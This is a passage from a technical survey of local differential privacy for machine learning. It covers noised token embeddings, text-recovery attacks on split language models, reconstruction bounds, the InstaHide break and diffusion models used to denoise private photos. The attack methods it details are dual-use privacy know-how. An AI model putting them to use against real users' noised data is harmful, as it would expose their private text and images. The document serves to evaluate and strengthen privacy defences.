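The guarantee applies to one token at a time. For two tokens with vectors x and x′, the privacy budget is η·‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the L2 distance between the vectors and η is the budget per unit of distance.

The noise z has a density proportional to exp(−η‖z‖), which falls with the length of z and is the same in every direction. As with Laplace noise, the triangle inequality then limits the ratio between a message's densities under the two tokens. The limit here is exp(η‖x − x′‖). Shortening the vector afterwards is post-processing, because the length limit is the same for every token.

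To sample z, the device draws a length and a direction separately. In d dimensions, the volume at distance l from the origin grows like l^(d−1), so the length has a density proportional to l^(d−1)·e^(−ηl). This is a gamma distribution with mean d/η and standard deviation √d/η. The device multiplies the length by a random point on the surface of the unit ball, which sets the direction. Mai and colleagues write that the point comes from the ball itself, which would give the wrong distribution in few dimensions but makes almost no difference in 768. For BERT Base at η = 100, the noise has a mean length of 7.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

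### What a stated η means

Suppose that the vectors of two near-synonyms lie 1 apart and those of two unrelated words lie 1.5 apart, which are round numbers roughly right for BERT Base. Each token gets independent noise, so the budgets of the tokens in a text add up. The table compares a 100-token text with a copy that has an unrelated word in place of each token. The last two columns give the success rate of the best possible test for telling the two candidates apart.

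| η | ε, near-synonyms | ε, unrelated words | ε, 100 tokens | Best test, near-synonyms | Best test, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 150 | 50.7% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 1,500 | 57.2% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 96.4% | over 99.99% |
| 500 | 500 | 750 | 75,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The noise hides more than a reader would expect from the ε columns, because it spreads over 768 dimensions, but at η = 100 it barely hides which of two near-synonyms the user typed. The guarantee also doesn't cover two texts of different lengths, since the server can count the vectors.

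The same η gives less protection in a model whose token vectors lie farther apart. The token vectors of T5, another family of language models, are much farther apart than those of BERT or GPT-2, so Mai and colleagues test T5 at η between 0.001 and 1, and BERT mostly at 50 to 500.

Split-and-Denoise also proves a lower bound on the error of a server that tries to remove the noise by itself, provided its estimate is right on average. The bound has e^(ηB) − 1 in its denominator, where B is the largest distance between two token vectors. At η = 100 and B = 1.5, the denominator is about 10^65, so the bound is effectively zero at the settings used for BERT.

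### Accuracy, and how much of it comes from the server

Mai and colleagues train small classifiers on the cleaned embeddings for four yes-or-no tasks. The classifiers judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether two news sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether one text implies another (RTE).

| Task | BERT Base, η = 100 | BERT Base, η = 500 | BERT Base, no noise | T5 Base, η = 0.001 | T5 Base, η = 1 | T5 Base, no noise |
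|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 68.8% | 69.4% | 75.1% | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| QQP | 66.7% | 68.8% | 72.8% | 66% | 69% | 72% |
| MRPC | 68.9% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| RTE | 59.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 57% | 62% | 63% |

The average loss compared with the same model without noise is 4.3% for BERT, 4.5% for T5 and 5.3% for GPT-2. These losses look small partly because the scores have little room to fall. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so a classifier that labels every sentence grammatical does as well as the noised models.

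AUC is more informative, since always giving the same answer scores 0.5. On QQP with BERT Base at η = 100, Split-and-Denoise reaches 0.675. Sending the noisy vectors without denoising reaches 0.535, and replacing each word with the one nearest to its noisy vector reaches 0.513. On MRPC with GPT-2, Split-and-Denoise scores only 0.54 to 0.58, though it beats the alternatives.

At η = 0.01, the noise on each BERT Base vector has a length of about 76,800, and the server receives practically no information about the text. The AUC on QQP is still 0.650, so the server's reply can't be the source of that score. At η = 100, where the noise is 10,000 times smaller, the AUC is only 0.025 higher.

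The accuracy probably comes from the denoiser, which receives both the noisy vectors and the noise, and can recover the true text by subtracting one from the other. It is also a transformer of up to six layers, trained to reproduce the large model's embeddings, so it can do much of the work without the server. Mai and colleagues don't test it with random numbers in place of the server's reply, which would show how much the server contributes. At η = 0.01 the user could probably send nothing to the server and lose almost no accuracy. At η = 500 the server seems to help, since BERT Base gains more than three points on MRPC between η = 100 and η = 500.

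The main practical advantage is speed. Processing a 128-token text with BERT Base takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 420 and 2,021 seconds for two systems that compute on encrypted data. (The reported upload of 0.00014 MB must be a mistake, because 128 vectors of 768 numbers take about 0.4 MB.) The method doesn't yet generate text, because an error in one token would carry over into all the later ones. In trials with the larger models LLaMA and OPT-6.7B, Mai and colleagues found that accuracy still needed improvement.

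### Why noisy words are easier to restore than noisy pixels

Before noise is added, each token vector is one of the entries in a public table, which has about 30,000 entries for BERT. An attacker who guesses the right entry removes the noise completely, whereas an image denoiser estimates numbers that can take many values and nearly always leaves some error. If all tokens are equally common, the best guess is the entry nearest to the noisy vector.

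This makes recovery rise steeply as η increases. If all 30,000 vectors lay 1.5 apart, the nearest entry would be the right one about 2% of the time at η = 50, 39% at η = 100 and 94% at η = 150. Even at η = 150, the noise on each of the vector's 768 numbers is about five times as large as the number itself. An image with that much noise on every pixel would be hard to make out, but here the attacker only needs the noisy vector to be closer to the right entry than to any other.

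Mai and colleagues ran this nearest-vector attack and report much lower success. On BERT models it recovered fewer than 1% of tokens for η up to 500, and on GPT-2 models almost none for η up to 100. T5 resisted the attack only at far smaller values of η.

The BERT figure is hard to believe. For the attack to fail that badly at η = 500, unrelated tokens would have to be only about 0.13 apart, but BERT's vectors are already about 0.7 apart at their random starting values, before any training. The shortening in step 2 has little effect at η = 500, because the noise has a length of only about 1.5. At smaller η, the shortening may weaken the attack, because the search then favours tokens with short vectors. An attacker who knows η can undo most of this by stretching the vector back, since the length of the noise hardly varies.

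The search for the nearest vector may contain an error. Mai and colleagues' word-replacement baseline uses the same search, and on BERT Base the resulting embedding has the same similarity to the clean one, 0.470, at η = 50, 100 and 500, although a tenfold change in the noise should have changed which words the search returned.

In the paper's second attack, the attacker tries to infer a Twitter user's gender from the noisy vectors. Accuracy stays around 50% for BERT up to η = 1,500 and starts to rise for T5 only from η = 600. But the nearest-vector attack works on T5 at much smaller values of η, and an attacker who has the words can infer gender as well as someone reading the tweet. The gender attack was therefore either weak or tested on tweets that contain few signs of gender, so its failure is poor evidence of privacy.

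### Recovering text from vectors without noise

Instead of adding noise, some systems run several layers of the model on the user's device, in the hope that the vectors it sends no longer resemble the words. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, split the 32 layers of Mistral 7B between a home computer and a rented server. An attack network that guessed each token from its vector alone recovered 58.8% of tokens with two local layers, 44.3% with four, 44.8% with six and 34.8% with eight.

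These figures vary by about 10 points between runs because the test set had only 221 tokens. Cunningham treats them as a lower bound on the leakage. The network trained on only about 880 examples and ignored neighbouring words. Cunningham also assumes that the server doesn't have the weights of the local layers. Mistral's weights are public, so the user would have to fine-tune those layers (train them a little further) to make their weights private.

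Knowing the weights helps the attacker a great deal. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) attacked GPT-2, a much smaller model, with about as much training data as Cunningham used. Their attacker shortlists 32 candidate tokens for each position, runs them through its own copy of the local layers, and keeps the sequences whose vectors best match the ones received. This recovers 97.4% of tokens with three local layers and 94.2% with six. The client had fine-tuned its layers, while the attacker used the original public ones. With the fine-tuned layers, the attacker's recovery after six layers rose only to 94.8%, so this light fine-tuning hid very little.

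The attacker recovered a much smaller share of whole passages than of individual tokens, getting 43% of the 32-token passages exactly right after three layers and 14% after six. The token figure is the relevant one for a user worried about a single name or account number. Recovery also varied with the type of text, as a simpler attack without the matching step recovered about 63% of tokens from Wikipedia text but every token of synthetic clinical notes written from templates.

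Another attack, SipIt, does about as well on the same vectors by reconstructing the input one token at a time. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) reports that SipIt recovers 95.2% of tokens after six layers using the public weights.

With exact vectors, an attacker can also tell whether a reconstruction is right. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), an attack on GPT-2 recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it considered more candidates for each position. The remaining mismatch between the vectors was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for exact reconstructions than for failed ones. The attack's mistakes were mostly in common function words, and it almost never got content words wrong.

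Running more layers on the user's device does eventually make tokens harder to recover. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes the basis for one family of attacks. The vectors inside a language model form a distinct cluster for each input token, so an attacker can train a classifier to identify the token. These clusters blur in later layers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports 96% to 99% recovery after layer 2 with its full three-phase attack, but only 20% to 31% at the last layer. The later phases matter most in deep layers. On Wikipedia text at layer 29, the first phase alone recovered 25% of tokens, and all three together recovered 59%. But a user who runs that many layers locally has little reason to use the server.

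Noise would interfere with all these attacks, especially the ones that look for an exact match, so their success rates don't apply to noised vectors. But the attacks show that a few local layers provide little protection, so in a system like Split-and-Denoise nearly all the protection has to come from the noise.

### Language models against word-by-word noise

A related group of mechanisms sends text instead of word vectors. The device replaces each word with a random one, favoring words of similar meaning. This works with any chatbot, but it also gives an attacker readable text from which to try to reconstruct the original.

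The best possible attack on a single word follows from Bayes' rule. Given the received word y, the attacker picks the original x′ that maximises

Pr(y | x′) · Pr(x′),

the chance that the mechanism turns x′ into y multiplied by how common x′ is. The first factor is public, and the attacker can estimate the second from similar texts. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, did this with 1,000 sentences that were not among those under attack. They then fine-tuned BERT to judge which of the ten likeliest originals best fits the surrounding words.

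On film reviews at ε = 4 per word, the attack recovered 47.0% of the replaced words without context and 50.3% with it. The best earlier attack recovered about 34%. An attacker who knew the true word frequencies would reach 49.9% and 52.5%, so the practical attack is close to what this approach can achieve. Context added only about three points, probably because the neighbouring words were noisy too.

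Large language models can use context much better, and they also know facts about the world. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, tested them as attackers on 284 short Wikipedia passages noised with MadLib, which adds noise to each word's vector and sends the word nearest to the result. The researchers prompted chatbots to restore the original text and fine-tuned smaller models such as OPT-6.7B on pairs of noised and clean text.

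Pang and colleagues count only the personal or identifying details, such as names, dates and places, that the noise removed. Their main success rate is the share of passages in which the model restored at least one of these details. The table gives that rate, followed by the average share of removed details that the model restored.

| Attacker | ε = 4 per word | ε = 8 per word | ε = 12 per word |
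|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2% / 1.0% | 77.1% / 26.8% | 94.0% / 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% / 0.7% | 65.5% / 16.7% | 91.2% / 46.6% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 6.0% / 0.6% | 59.5% / 12.5% | 82.4% / 31.6% |
| OPT-6.7B, fine-tuned, unseen passages | 4.3% / 0.5% | 45.4% / 8.5% | 63.6% / 17.5% |

The chatbots had probably read these passages during training. In one example about the Eurovision Song Contest of 2014, the noise changed the 59th edition to the 31st and scrambled the host city, but left "eurovision" and "2014" in place. GPT-4 recovered the edition, the city and the previous year's winning singer. Anyone who recognised the event could have looked these up, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could recover from a private email. The OPT-6.7B result is better evidence, because that model had not seen the passages and still restored about a sixth of the removed details at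 ε = 12. At ε = 4 every attacker fails, but the noise also destroys most of the text's meaning.

None of this breaks the guarantee, because the budget applies to each word separately. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) adds up the budget over whole documents. A restaurant review in its Yelp collection has 209 words on average, so ε = 1 per word becomes 208 for the review, and ε = 20 becomes 4,172. The paper tests four word-by-word mechanisms, including MadLib. The attacker shows a language model three pairs of noised and original texts, then asks it to restore the original of a fourth noised text.

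The restored texts are nearly always closer in meaning to the originals than the noised texts are. With MadLib at ε = 10 on Yelp, GPT-4o mini raised the average similarity from 0.45 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Restoring the text usually raised similarity less than moving to the next larger ε without any attack.

Meisenbacher and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can identify the author of a text. For ten Yelp reviewers, an attacker who trained on noised reviews named the right author 73.5% of the time at ε = 1 per word, compared with 95% for clean reviews. The average similarity between the noised reviews and the originals was only 0.17, so most of the meaning was gone, but 200 words still held enough traces of style to identify the author. After GPT-4o mini rewrote the reviews, the attacker's success fell to 25.6%, because the rewriting also removed traces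 of style. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that users run the rewriting step themselves before they share a text.

On emails from the energy company Enron, noised with MadLib at ε = 10, rewriting lowered an attacker's success at naming the sender from 28.4% to 25.5% when the attacker had trained on noised emails. An attacker trained only on clean emails did better after the rewriting, rising from 11.9% to 23.1%, because it made the noised emails look more like clean ones.

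## What a large ε can still guarantee

If the whole-input ε is small enough to hide everything, the server receives nothing useful, and the systems that classify well have whole-input budgets in the thousands or more. Researchers have proved that a useful message always leaks some information, and they have worked out which attackers it can still protect against.

### Useful messages can be told apart

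Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, study schemes that scramble each training example, publish the scrambled set and let anyone train an ordinary network on it. LDP noise is one way to scramble. They ask whether a cleverer encoding could hide its inputs completely and still be useful. Their theorem for encodings of single inputs assumes three things:

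- The encoding treats an input separately from its label.
- A network trained on encoded examples classifies encoded inputs with an error rate of at most e. This is also what a server does when it classifies noised photos.
- One encoding serves many tasks. There are m yes/no questions such that, for any fixed list of m answers, a random input disagrees with at least a fraction γ of the list 99% of the time. If the questions are independent and each splits the inputs in half, γ comes close to 1/2 as m grows.

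Under these conditions, an attacker who holds two random inputs with the same label and receives an encoding of one can tell which it was:

1. The attacker trains m classifiers, one per question, on encodings of its own data.
2. It runs them on the received encoding. On average, at most a fraction e of the answers are wrong for the true input, so by Markov's inequality a fraction γ or more are wrong at most e/γ of the time.
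3. It compares the answers with the known answers for the first candidate. If at least a fraction γ disagree, it picks the second candidate.

With e = 10% and γ = 0.45, this rule is wrong at most 22% of the time when the first candidate was encoded and at most 1% of the time when the second was, so it is right at least 88% of the time. For LDP, the accuracy ceiling already implies that a server can't read a balanced yes/no label correctly 90% of the time unless ε is at least 2.2. The theorem also covers encodings that have no ε, and it shows that they leak more than the label.

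The condition about many tasks is necessary. An encoding built for a single task could send only the correct label and hide everything else, but the device would then have to classify the input itself. For a single task, Carlini and colleagues analyze a device that encodes an input many times and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. They prove that if the vote is almost always right, the scheme already contains a nearly perfect classifier. Otherwise, the network gets some inputs wrong on about half of their encodings and others right on most of theirs, and its answers help distinguish the two groups of inputs.

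They also prove a much weaker result for encodings that process a whole dataset at once. The attacker's edge over guessing is then about 1/(3n) for n training examples, or less than one in 100,000 for a dataset of 50,000.

All these attacks tell candidates apart. Carlini and colleagues point out that their theorems don't rule out an encoding that prevents reconstruction.

### How InstaHide failed

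InstaHide, which won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, did not prevent reconstruction either. In its strongest version it mixes a private photo with another private photo and four public ones, using random weights that add up to one. It then flips the sign of each pixel value at random, and mixes the labels with the same weights. Its designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private photos. Carlini and colleagues broke it in three stages:

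1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the sign flips irrelevant.
2. They trained a network on other photos to recognise whether two encodings share a private photo. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others from the same group was right 96% of the time. This was enough to work out which encodings came from which photos.
3. They read most of the mixing weights off the mixed labels. Then they used gradient descent to find the 100 photos that best explained all the encodings, treating the public photos as random noise.

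The attack took under an hour and produced nearly identical copies of all 100 photos. Mixing in more public photos would make the attack easier, because a sum of many photos behaves more like Gaussian noise. Publishing each photo only once doesn't help much either. In a test with three public photos per mix, an attacker who had the public collection identified all three 69% of the time, and subtracting them left an almost perfect copy of the private photo.

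Each private photo went into about 100 encodings. Under LDP, a designer would have had to add up the budgets for all of them and would have noticed the accumulated privacy loss. InstaHide has no finite ε to add up, because two different photos can almost never produce the same encoding.

### Settling for protection against reconstruction

Two years earlier, Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, had proposed the weaker goal of preventing accurate reconstruction. They argue that this is enough against a curious onlooker, such as an employee who sees each user's message but knows little about the user. Against a powerful outsider who studies the finished model, they see no effective protection except a small ε.

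Their definition starts from the attacker's prior over the input X. The attacker wants some function f(X), such as a low-resolution version of a photo, and succeeds if the error L of its guess is at most a tolerance α. A mechanism protects against reconstruction at level p if, for every message z and every method v of turning a message into a guess,

Pr[L(f(X), v(z)) ≤ α | message = z] ≤ p.

The condition applies to each message separately, so no user can be unlucky and send a revealing one.

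If no guess made without the message succeeds with probability above p₀, then ε-LDP provides this protection with p = e^ε · p₀. The proof uses Bayes' rule, Pr(x | z) = Pr(x) · Pr(z | x) / Pr(z). The denominator is the average of Pr(z | x′) over the inputs x′ that the attacker thinks possible, and LDP makes every Pr(z | x′) at least e^(−ε) · Pr(z | x). So the message can raise the probability of an input by at most a factor of e^ε. The same limit holds for the total probability of the inputs within the tolerance of a guess.

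Bhowmick and colleagues add their noise to the model updates that phones send in federated learning. The server then adds more noise to the combined update, which provides central differential privacy. Updates need protection because, for simple models such as logistic regression, the update from one example is the example multiplied by a number.

The proof doesn't depend on what the message contains, so it also holds for a noised photo or sentence, provided ε covers the whole input. LDP-Slicing's budget of 250,880 per face is too large for the bound to limit any attacker. A face of 12,544 pixels with 24 bits each has 2^301,056 possible versions, so even an attacker who thinks them all equally likely has p₀ = e^(−208,676), and the bound exceeds 1.

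For images, Bhowmick and colleagues work out the case of an attacker who wants a coarse version of the photo, made up of k numbers and rescaled to length 1. Let a be the cosine similarity that a guess must reach, where 1 means a perfect match up to brightness scaling. If the attacker's prior is nowhere more than e^ρ times as dense as the uniform one, its success for a up to 0.71 is at most

e^(ε + ρ) · (1 − a²)^(k/2).

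With k = 64 (an 8 × 8 thumbnail), a = 0.7, ε = 8 and a uniform prior (ρ = 0), the bound is about one in a million. But real thumbnails are far from uniformly distributed. If pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a plain grey square has a similarity of 0.89 to the typical photo, so a blind guess nearly always succeeds. Describing that prior requires a ρ of at least 21, which makes the bound vacuous at any ε. A designer can subtract the average brightness first, but photos have many other regularities.

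For text, they assume that a user has typed the j-th most common word with probability m/j (or 1 for the m most common words). The chance of blindly guessing most of the user's words then shrinks exponentially as m grows. They recommend that people contribute only after typing many different words, and that ε be at most a small fraction of m.

### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned the same idea into a general definition. Their attacker sees a trained model, knows every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct that one. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can reconstruct the record to within error η with probability above γ. Unlike Bhowmick and colleagues, they average over messages, which lets the definition work with Gaussian noise.

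The key quantity is κ, the success rate of the best guess made without seeing the message. For a user who sends one noised input x, the bound follows from a thought experiment. Give the attacker a message M(x₀) made from some fixed photo x₀ that has nothing to do with the user. Whatever the attacker does with it amounts to a blind guess, which succeeds with probability at most κ. Now give the attacker the real message M(x). Under LDP, the messages that lead to a successful guess are at most e^ε times as likely as before, so the attacker's success is at most

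κ · e^ε.

Under (ε, δ)-LDP, the limit is κe^ε + δ. The bound is empty once κe^ε reaches 1, which happens at ε = ln(1/κ).

| Blind success κ | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 15 | Empty from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.0003% | 0.3% | empty | ε = 13.8 |
| 10^-3 | 0.27% | empty | empty | ε = 6.9 |

The formula for a prior q uses odds instead of probabilities, so it always gives a figure below 100%. For κ = 10^-6 and ε = 15, that figure is 77%, so the message may still leave the attacker in some doubt.

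The fixed photo x₀ can be any photo, and a good choice improves the bound. For the 28 × 28 image with Laplace noise, the noise is scaled to the L1 distance of 784 between the all-black and all-white photos. A mid-grey photo is at most 392 from any other photo, so using it as x₀ replaces e^ε with e^(ε/2). At κ = 10^-6 and ε = 15, this limits the attacker's average success to at most 0.18%, whereas the bound with e^ε exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The exponent is also halved for features with a clipped L1 norm if x₀ is the all-zero vector.

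Balle and colleagues also tested an attack in which a network reconstructs a missing training image from a classifier's weights. It recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they trained the MNIST classifiers with differential privacy, the attack failed at values of ε far larger than those needed to stop membership inference, and the classifiers lost little accuracy. At small ε, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the correct ones.

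### How close the noisy image is to the original

Those bounds limit how often an attacker succeeds. *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) calculates how good a reconstruction is on average. The attacker is a malicious server in federated learning that replaces the shared model with one whose gradient is the user's input. The server therefore receives the input, scaled down to length C if it is longer, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC on each value. A phone that clips a photo and adds noise to it would send the same message.

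For N pixels, they derive three limits on the quality of this noisy image:

- The expected MSE is at least C²σ².
- The expected PSNR is at most 10 · log₁₀(range²/(C²σ²)), where range is the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. (The proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction, but for 1,000 pixels the error is under 0.01 decibels.)
- The expected correlation with the original is at most 1/√(1 + Nσ²).

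For an input of 1,000 pixels, the table compares these limits with the worst case in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023), where the attacker has a list of candidates that includes the true input. For one message with Gaussian noise, the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + 1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| σ | Right pick from 10 candidates | Right pick from a million | Correlation of the noisy image |
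|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.39 | 90% | 1.4% | 8% |
| 1 | 39% | 0.009% | 3% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.0002% | 0.3% |

The column for 10 candidates also gives the maximum accuracy of a classifier with ten equally common classes. At σ = 0.39, such a classifier could in principle reach 90%, while an attacker with a million equally likely candidates would be right at most 1.4% of the time. The budget at that noise level is about ε = 34 with δ = 10^-5, so the bound κe^ε + δ exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. A mechanism with a large ε can therefore still give real protection, but a designer has to analyse that particular mechanism to show it.

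If the server gets ten noisy copies of the same input, it can average them. At σ = 1, this raises the limit on its chance of picking the true input from ten equally likely candidates from 39% to 97%.

Ziller and colleagues checked their limits on 100 ImageNet photos. The MSE and PSNR limits were accurate when clipping left the photos unchanged, and the correlation limit was close when clipping shrank all of them. But the limits apply only to the noisy image itself, before an attacker processes it. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the MSE limit is 1, yet an attacker who knows only that pixels lie between 0 and 1 can guess mid-grey for every pixel and get an MSE of at most 0.25. The correlation limit is harder to beat because rescaling the image doesn't change its correlation with the original, but smoothing can raise it. If the photo consisted of uniform patches of 25 pixels, averaging over each patch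 would raise the correlation at σ = 1 from 3% to about 16%.

Ziller and colleagues warn that an attacker with a strong image prior, such as a diffusion model, could do much better than their limits, and they recommend reporting those limits together with the worst-case figure. They also call the worst case unrealistic, since an attacker who already has the photo wouldn't need to reconstruct it. That holds for reconstruction, but the worst case is realistic for an attacker who has photos of 1,000 employees and wants to know which one sent the message.

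### Mechanisms that leak differently at the same ε

κe^ε differs from the figures for Gaussian noise because it is the same for every mechanism with a given ε. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compares seven LDP mechanisms for data that takes one of k possible values, such as an emoji or a web address. It uses quantitative information flow, a theory for measuring how much a message improves an attacker's expected gain, for any prior and any goal.

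Besides K-ary randomised response, the mechanisms include:

- Subset selection sends a set of values that includes the true one more often than chance.
- Local hashing sorts all the values into g groups at random and sends the sorting rule with a randomised group number. The binary version uses two groups, and the optimised version about e^ε + 1.
- Unary encoding writes the value as k bits with a single 1 and flips bits at random. The symmetric version flips zeros and ones equally often. The optimised version keeps the 1 half the time and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

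The seventh mechanism adds Laplace noise to the k bits and rounds the results to 0 or 1 at a cut-off. The table gives the success rate of an attacker who considers 100 values equally likely and gets one guess, so a random guess is right 1% of the time.

| Mechanism | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-ary randomised response | 2.7% | 35.5% | 96.8% |
| Subset selection | 1.9% | 26.4% | 96.8% |
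| Optimised local hashing | 1.9% | 23.4% | 49.7% |
| Optimised unary encoding | 1.9% | 23.4% | 49.7% |
| Symmetric unary encoding | 1.6% | 7.4% | 45.7% |
| Binary local hashing | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

(For subset selection, the printed formula is correct only when there are exactly k possible subsets. The figures here use p/ω, where ω is the size of the subset and p the probability that it contains the true value.)

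The differences are largest at moderate ε. Binary local hashing reveals at most which half of the values contains the true one, so it at most doubles the attacker's chance of a correct guess. This limit also holds for other priors and goals, including getting within some tolerance of the truth. For this mechanism, 2κ can replace κe^ε.

The order changes for an attacker who has narrowed the 100 values down to two. At ε = 4, that attacker is right 74% of the time against binary local hashing, because half of all sorting rules put the two values in different groups, and the reported group then almost always identifies the right one. Against K-ary randomised response, the attacker is right only 67% of the time, because the message is usually a third value, which doesn't help tell the two apart.

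Some comparisons between mechanisms do hold for all attackers. Gonze and colleagues call one mechanism a refinement of another if it never leaks more on average, whatever the attacker's prior and goal. This holds when the refined mechanism's output can be produced by adding randomness to the other's output. With only two possible values, for instance, symmetric unary encoding is equivalent to randomised response that sometimes sends a blank, so it leaks less to every attacker than randomised response does. For several of the mechanisms, they prove that lowering ε always gives a refinement. They also find cases where a mechanism considered optimal for accuracy is strictly dominated by another.

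Their framework also exposed an error in an earlier formula for attacks on local hashing. For a yes/no value at ε = 1, the old formula gives the attacker a 47.5% success rate against optimised local hashing, which is worse than random guessing. The corrected figure is 61.3%.

### The trouble with κ

Balle and colleagues see it as an advantage that their bound depends on the attacker only through a single number, κ, which a designer can discuss with domain experts. They add that the estimate of κ may not need to be cautious, because real attackers rarely know all the other training records. This reason doesn't apply at inference, where the message depends on only one input.

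Estimating κ for photos or text is difficult. Testing blind guesses on a public collection gives only a lower limit, since a better guess may exist. For a single guess, it takes about 3 million examples without a hit to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than once in a million. Those examples must also resemble what this attacker expects from this user. κ is much higher for someone who knows where the user was that day, or has seen the user's earlier photos, than for a stranger.

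The most common input also determines κ, even if nearly all inputs are rare. If one message in a thousand to a chatbot is just "thanks", then κ for exact recovery is at least 10^-3, and the bound guarantees nothing for any user once ε reaches 6.9. Bayes' rule is more informative here because it bounds the probability of each text separately. If the attacker gives a user's text a prior probability of 10^-30, seeing one noised message with ε = 60 can't raise that probability above 0.1%.

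κ depends on what the attacker wants to know. For an image of a digit, the chance of guessing every pixel is negligible, but the chance of guessing the digit is 10%, so the bound for the digit guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.3. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) reports the same problem for models trained on census-type data, where blind guesses of a single attribute are so often right that the bound can guarantee nothing. For the attribute "sex", the best attack succeeded 65% of the time, while the bound allowed 84%.

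Similarly, a Yelp review with a prior probability below 10^-100 is practically impossible to recover word for word, even at a total budget of 208. But for an attacker choosing among ten reviewers, κ is about 10%, so the bound doesn't rule out the author identification that Meisenbacher and colleagues achieved at that budget.

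## Diffusion models as attackers on noised images

The 2019 attack that Ryu and colleagues ran on Arden's features relied on almost no information about photos except that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, encodes far more. Many privacy mechanisms add Gaussian noise, so an attacker can download a public diffusion model and run it on a noised photo without further training.

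### Matching the noise to a step

During training, the model sees a clean image x₀ mixed with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n.

Here n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, usually step 1,000. The network learns to estimate n from x_t. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise at the last step and removes a little at a time.

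A noised photo looks like one of the states in between. If the phone sends z = x + σn, dividing z by √(1 + σ²) gives the formula above with a_t = 1/(1 + σ²). The attacker therefore does the following:

1. Rescale the pixels to the range that the model expects, usually −1 to 1. This also rescales the noise.
2. Find the step with the same noise level. If no step fits exactly, take the next noisier one and add the missing noise.
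3. Divide by √(1 + σ²) and run the model from that step down to zero.

### The average original and a sampled one

Many clean photos could have produced the same noisy one. A single pass through the network gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · n̂)/√a_t, where n̂ is the estimated noise. If the network is perfectly trained, this estimate is the average of all possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is. That average has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate, but it is blurry because it combines many different sharp photos.

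Running all the remaining denoising steps, with a little fresh noise at each, produces one sample from the possible originals instead of their average. The sample looks like a real photo even where the noisy photo carries no information about the original. Suppose the noisy photo of a face leaves a 70% chance that the person has a mole. The average shows a mole at 70% strength, while a sample shows either a full mole or clear skin and matches the truth 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An attacker who always guesses that there is a mole is right 70% of the time.

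The sample also has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. Given the message, the true photo and the sampled one are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance of that distribution, whereas the average's expected squared error equals the variance. The sharp sample's PSNR is therefore 3 decibels lower than the blurred average's, even though the sharp picture may show a viewer more.

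### An example with a 32 × 32 photo

A colour photo of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two photos are at most √3,072 = 55.4 apart in L2 distance. If the phone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every value, the noisy photo has a PSNR of 6 decibels and is hard to make out.

The ratio of largest distance to noise is 55.4/0.5, or about 111. For ratios this large, ε at δ = 10^-5 is close to half the square of the ratio plus 4.26 times the ratio, which gives about 6,600 for the whole image. (The standard Gaussian formula would give 537, but its proof doesn't cover ε above 1.)

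On the model's scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a_t = 0.5. In the most common schedule, this noise level occurs at about step 260 of 1,000, so the model has to run only the last quarter of its denoising steps, which are the easier ones.

A good reconstruction here does not violate the differential privacy guarantee. Post-processing cannot weaken that guarantee, so the denoised photo has the same ε as the noisy one, and an ε of 6,600 rules out essentially nothing. A whole-image ε of 8 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 33 times the full range of a pixel.

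### How much noise stops the attack

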